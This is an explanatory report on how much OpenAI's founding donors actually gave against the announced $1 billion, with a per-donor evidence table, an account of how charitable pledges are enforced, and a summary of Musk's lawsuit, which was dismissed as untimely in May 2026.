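Much of the money came from donors whom OpenAI did not name at its launch. In 2017, Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, awarded $30 million to be paid over three years, and its head, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Newell gave $20 million in 2018, and together the two donors gave more than Musk did.

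Subtracting these two donors' gifts leaves $83.2 million, so the nine founding donors gave at most about 8.3% of the $1 billion in recorded contributions. Their real total was probably lower, because the $83.2 million also includes gifts from other later donors such as Jaan Tallinn. At the low end, Musk's money and a forgiven loan, probably from Altman, add up to $41.8 million, not counting anything from Hoffman.

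| Founding donor | Amount paid | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About $38 million | His testimony; undisputed facts in the January 2026 court order | High |
| Sam Altman | $3.78 million | Forgiven loan in the 2016 tax return | Moderate, because the lender's identity is an inference |
| Greg Brockman | None of the $100,000 he promised | His testimony | High |
| Reid Hoffman | Unknown | Altman's testimony that Hoffman's foundation was a major donor in 2018 | High that he paid, low on the amount |
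| Jessica Livingston | Undisclosed | Brockman's 2015 email naming her as a donor | Low |
| Peter Thiel | No recorded gift | The same email, and the launch post | Low, because a gift could be anonymous |
| Amazon Web Services | No known figure | 2016 emails about the terms of its help | Low |
| Infosys | No known figure | The launch post | Low |
| YC Research | No recorded gift of its own | YC.org's grants of other people's money | Moderate |

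Musk's own figure has fallen over time. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. Fortune (2025) later put the amount at around $45 million. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him several times whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion. Musk answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", and argued that his reputation and ideas had value too, according to Bloomberg.

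The court order on FindLaw breaks the $38 million down. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, until he stopped, and paid $12.7 million toward OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. If he paid the rent evenly, about $2.3 million of it fell in 2020. The nonprofit received $2.7 million in contributions that year, so all other donors would have given only about $0.4 million. Musk also gave Teslas to four employees he chose.

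The amount in Altman's row comes from OpenAI's 2016 return, which lists a single noncash contribution of $3,784,637, valued at "Loan Balance", according to Siviq. Forgiving a loan in effect gives the borrower the unpaid balance. Siviq's data do not identify the lender, but Altman is the most likely one, because the return reports transactions with insiders and the known gifts of his co-chair, Musk, took other forms. The remaining contributions that year were exactly $10 million in cash.

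Even with the loan, Altman's recorded giving is well below the $10 million that Brockman attributed to him in 2015. He also supported the laboratory through Brockman's early pay package at OpenAI, which WIRED reports was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages his wealth. The stake may have helped OpenAI keep a founder, but it doesn't count toward the pledge because the nonprofit did not receive it.

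### YC Research and the gifts of computing

The launch post names YC Research, while the court order and the tax data refer to YC.org. These were probably the public and legal names of one nonprofit, since both were linked to Y Combinator and Altman. OpenAI had also used the name YC Research before its launch. If the two were the same, YC Research, the ninth founding donor, mainly passed on other donors' money. YC.org granted OpenAI $16,028,500 in 2017, according to Cause IQ, nearly half of the contributions OpenAI received that year. Some of this was Musk's money, because he gave through YC.org at first. Adding YC.org's grant to Musk's $38 million would therefore count part of the money twice.

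No figure has surfaced for Amazon or Infosys, and their contributions are harder to assess because companies can give services instead of cash. A charity doesn't report donated services, such as free computing time, as contributions on its Form 990. Amazon could therefore have helped OpenAI considerably without adding to the $133.2 million.

Microsoft and Nvidia also provided computing to OpenAI, though neither was a founding donor. The court order describes Microsoft's 2016 "donation" as discounted computing in exchange for being named as a sponsor, which is closer to a purchase than a gift. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave OpenAI a supercomputer, according to techyes (2026), a website that copied The Verge's report on the trial exhibits.

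### Whether the donors broke a promise

The nine donors' recorded contributions fell at least $917 million short of the announced $1 billion. The shortfall is not clear evidence of a default, because OpenAI had said at the start that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years. From 2016 through 2018 it spent $91.5 million and received $96.9 million. Even at the 2018 rate of spending, $1 billion would have lasted about nineteen years.

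The donations also came close to Altman and Musk's private February 2016 budget of $105 million over three years, reaching 92% of it. Musk and Altman together gave much less than the $90 million they were expected to give, but new donors such as Open Philanthropy and Newell made up most of the difference.

This defense works for 2016 and most of 2017 but fails for 2018. OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million that year and got half of it, while its expenses exceeded its contributions. If OpenAI had had close to $900 million in reliable unpaid commitments, it could have asked those donors for the other $50 million. Instead, it was looking for new donors. This shortfall is better evidence against the $1 billion commitment than the 13% figure, which mostly reflects how little OpenAI had planned to spend.

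Most of the responsibility belongs to Musk, since he had offered to cover whatever the others did not. He conceded at the trial, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes", according to techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). He explained that he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders in 2017. That might justify stopping, particularly if they were planning a business he had not agreed to fund, but he still promised to make up the shortfall and didn't. Brockman clearly broke a smaller promise. Nobody can say whether Hoffman and most of the others fell short, because their individual amounts are unknown.

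OpenAI soon stopped depending on gifts. Its founders say they realized in early 2017 that their goal would take billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the for-profit arm, the amount the founding donors had announced, in return for a share of profits capped at $20 billion. If OpenAI was right about its costs, even the full $1 billion in gifts would only have delayed its turn to investors.

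The change also gave donors a reason to reconsider their pledges. When Altman described his commercial plans to Microsoft in March 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had paid to gather talent for a closed, for-profit company. A donor who agreed with Scott could reasonably have refused to pay the rest of a pledge, though OpenAI needed investors partly because donors had not paid enough.

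### When the law enforces a pledge

Under state contract law, an ordinary promise to make a gift is usually unenforceable. The main exceptions are when the charity gives something in return, such as putting the donor's name on a building, or when it reasonably relies on the promise, for instance by signing a construction contract.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, goes further and treats a charitable pledge as binding even without proof that the charity relied on it. Iowa's supreme court has adopted that rule. But in 1989, Massachusetts's highest court refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, because the synagogue had given nothing in return and had not relied on the promise. Under any of these rules, a court must also know who promised what.

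The launch post would be a poor basis for a claim because it gave only a collective total. OpenAI would have had a better case against Musk, who had put his offer in writing. It could have argued that it relied on the offer when it announced the $1 billion and hired researchers. But Musk had set no payment dates, his share depended on what eight other donors gave, and he made the offer before the nonprofit legally existed. Brockman's $100,000 was a definite sum, but he mentioned it in an email to another prospective donor, and OpenAI probably did not rely on it.

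There is no sign that OpenAI ever went to court to collect a founding donor's pledge.

### Musk's lawsuit and the conditions on his gifts

Musk's lawsuit, filed in federal court in August 2024, raised the opposite question of whether a donor who has already paid can hold the charity to conditions. Musk claimed he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source, meaning it would share its technology publicly. If he was right, his gifts might have created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a specific charitable purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create such a trust.

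OpenAI denied that there were any conditions. In its 2025 motion, it pointed out that its tax filings and audited statements had reported no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to them and never objected. It also argued that the conditions he claimed only repeated its public mission, which governs every donation it receives. This is a strong argument, since otherwise any donor could claim a charity's mission statement as a condition of the gift. It also helps OpenAI that, according to the court order, its 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk.

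In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial. She reasoned that a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust even if that purpose is already part of the charity's mission, as when a donor gives to a hospital for medical research. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost his right to sue by giving through intermediaries.

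The trial ended on May 18, 2026, without settling the question. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) "as untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

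Musk had three years to sue on the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He therefore had to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the alleged wrong before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. He testified that he realized what had happened only in 2022, when OpenAI was preparing to take $10 billion from Microsoft. This was hard to defend because Altman had sent him proposed terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk answered that OpenAI had hidden how far the change went.

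The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts carried conditions. Savitt therefore went too far when he said in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that the jury had found Musk's "stories were just that: stories, not facts". Musk also overstated his case when he wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, because the jury never considered whether they had.

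Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No decision on an appeal is known as of early December 2026. To revive the case, Musk would first have to overcome the finding that he sued too late, which Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict would be difficult.
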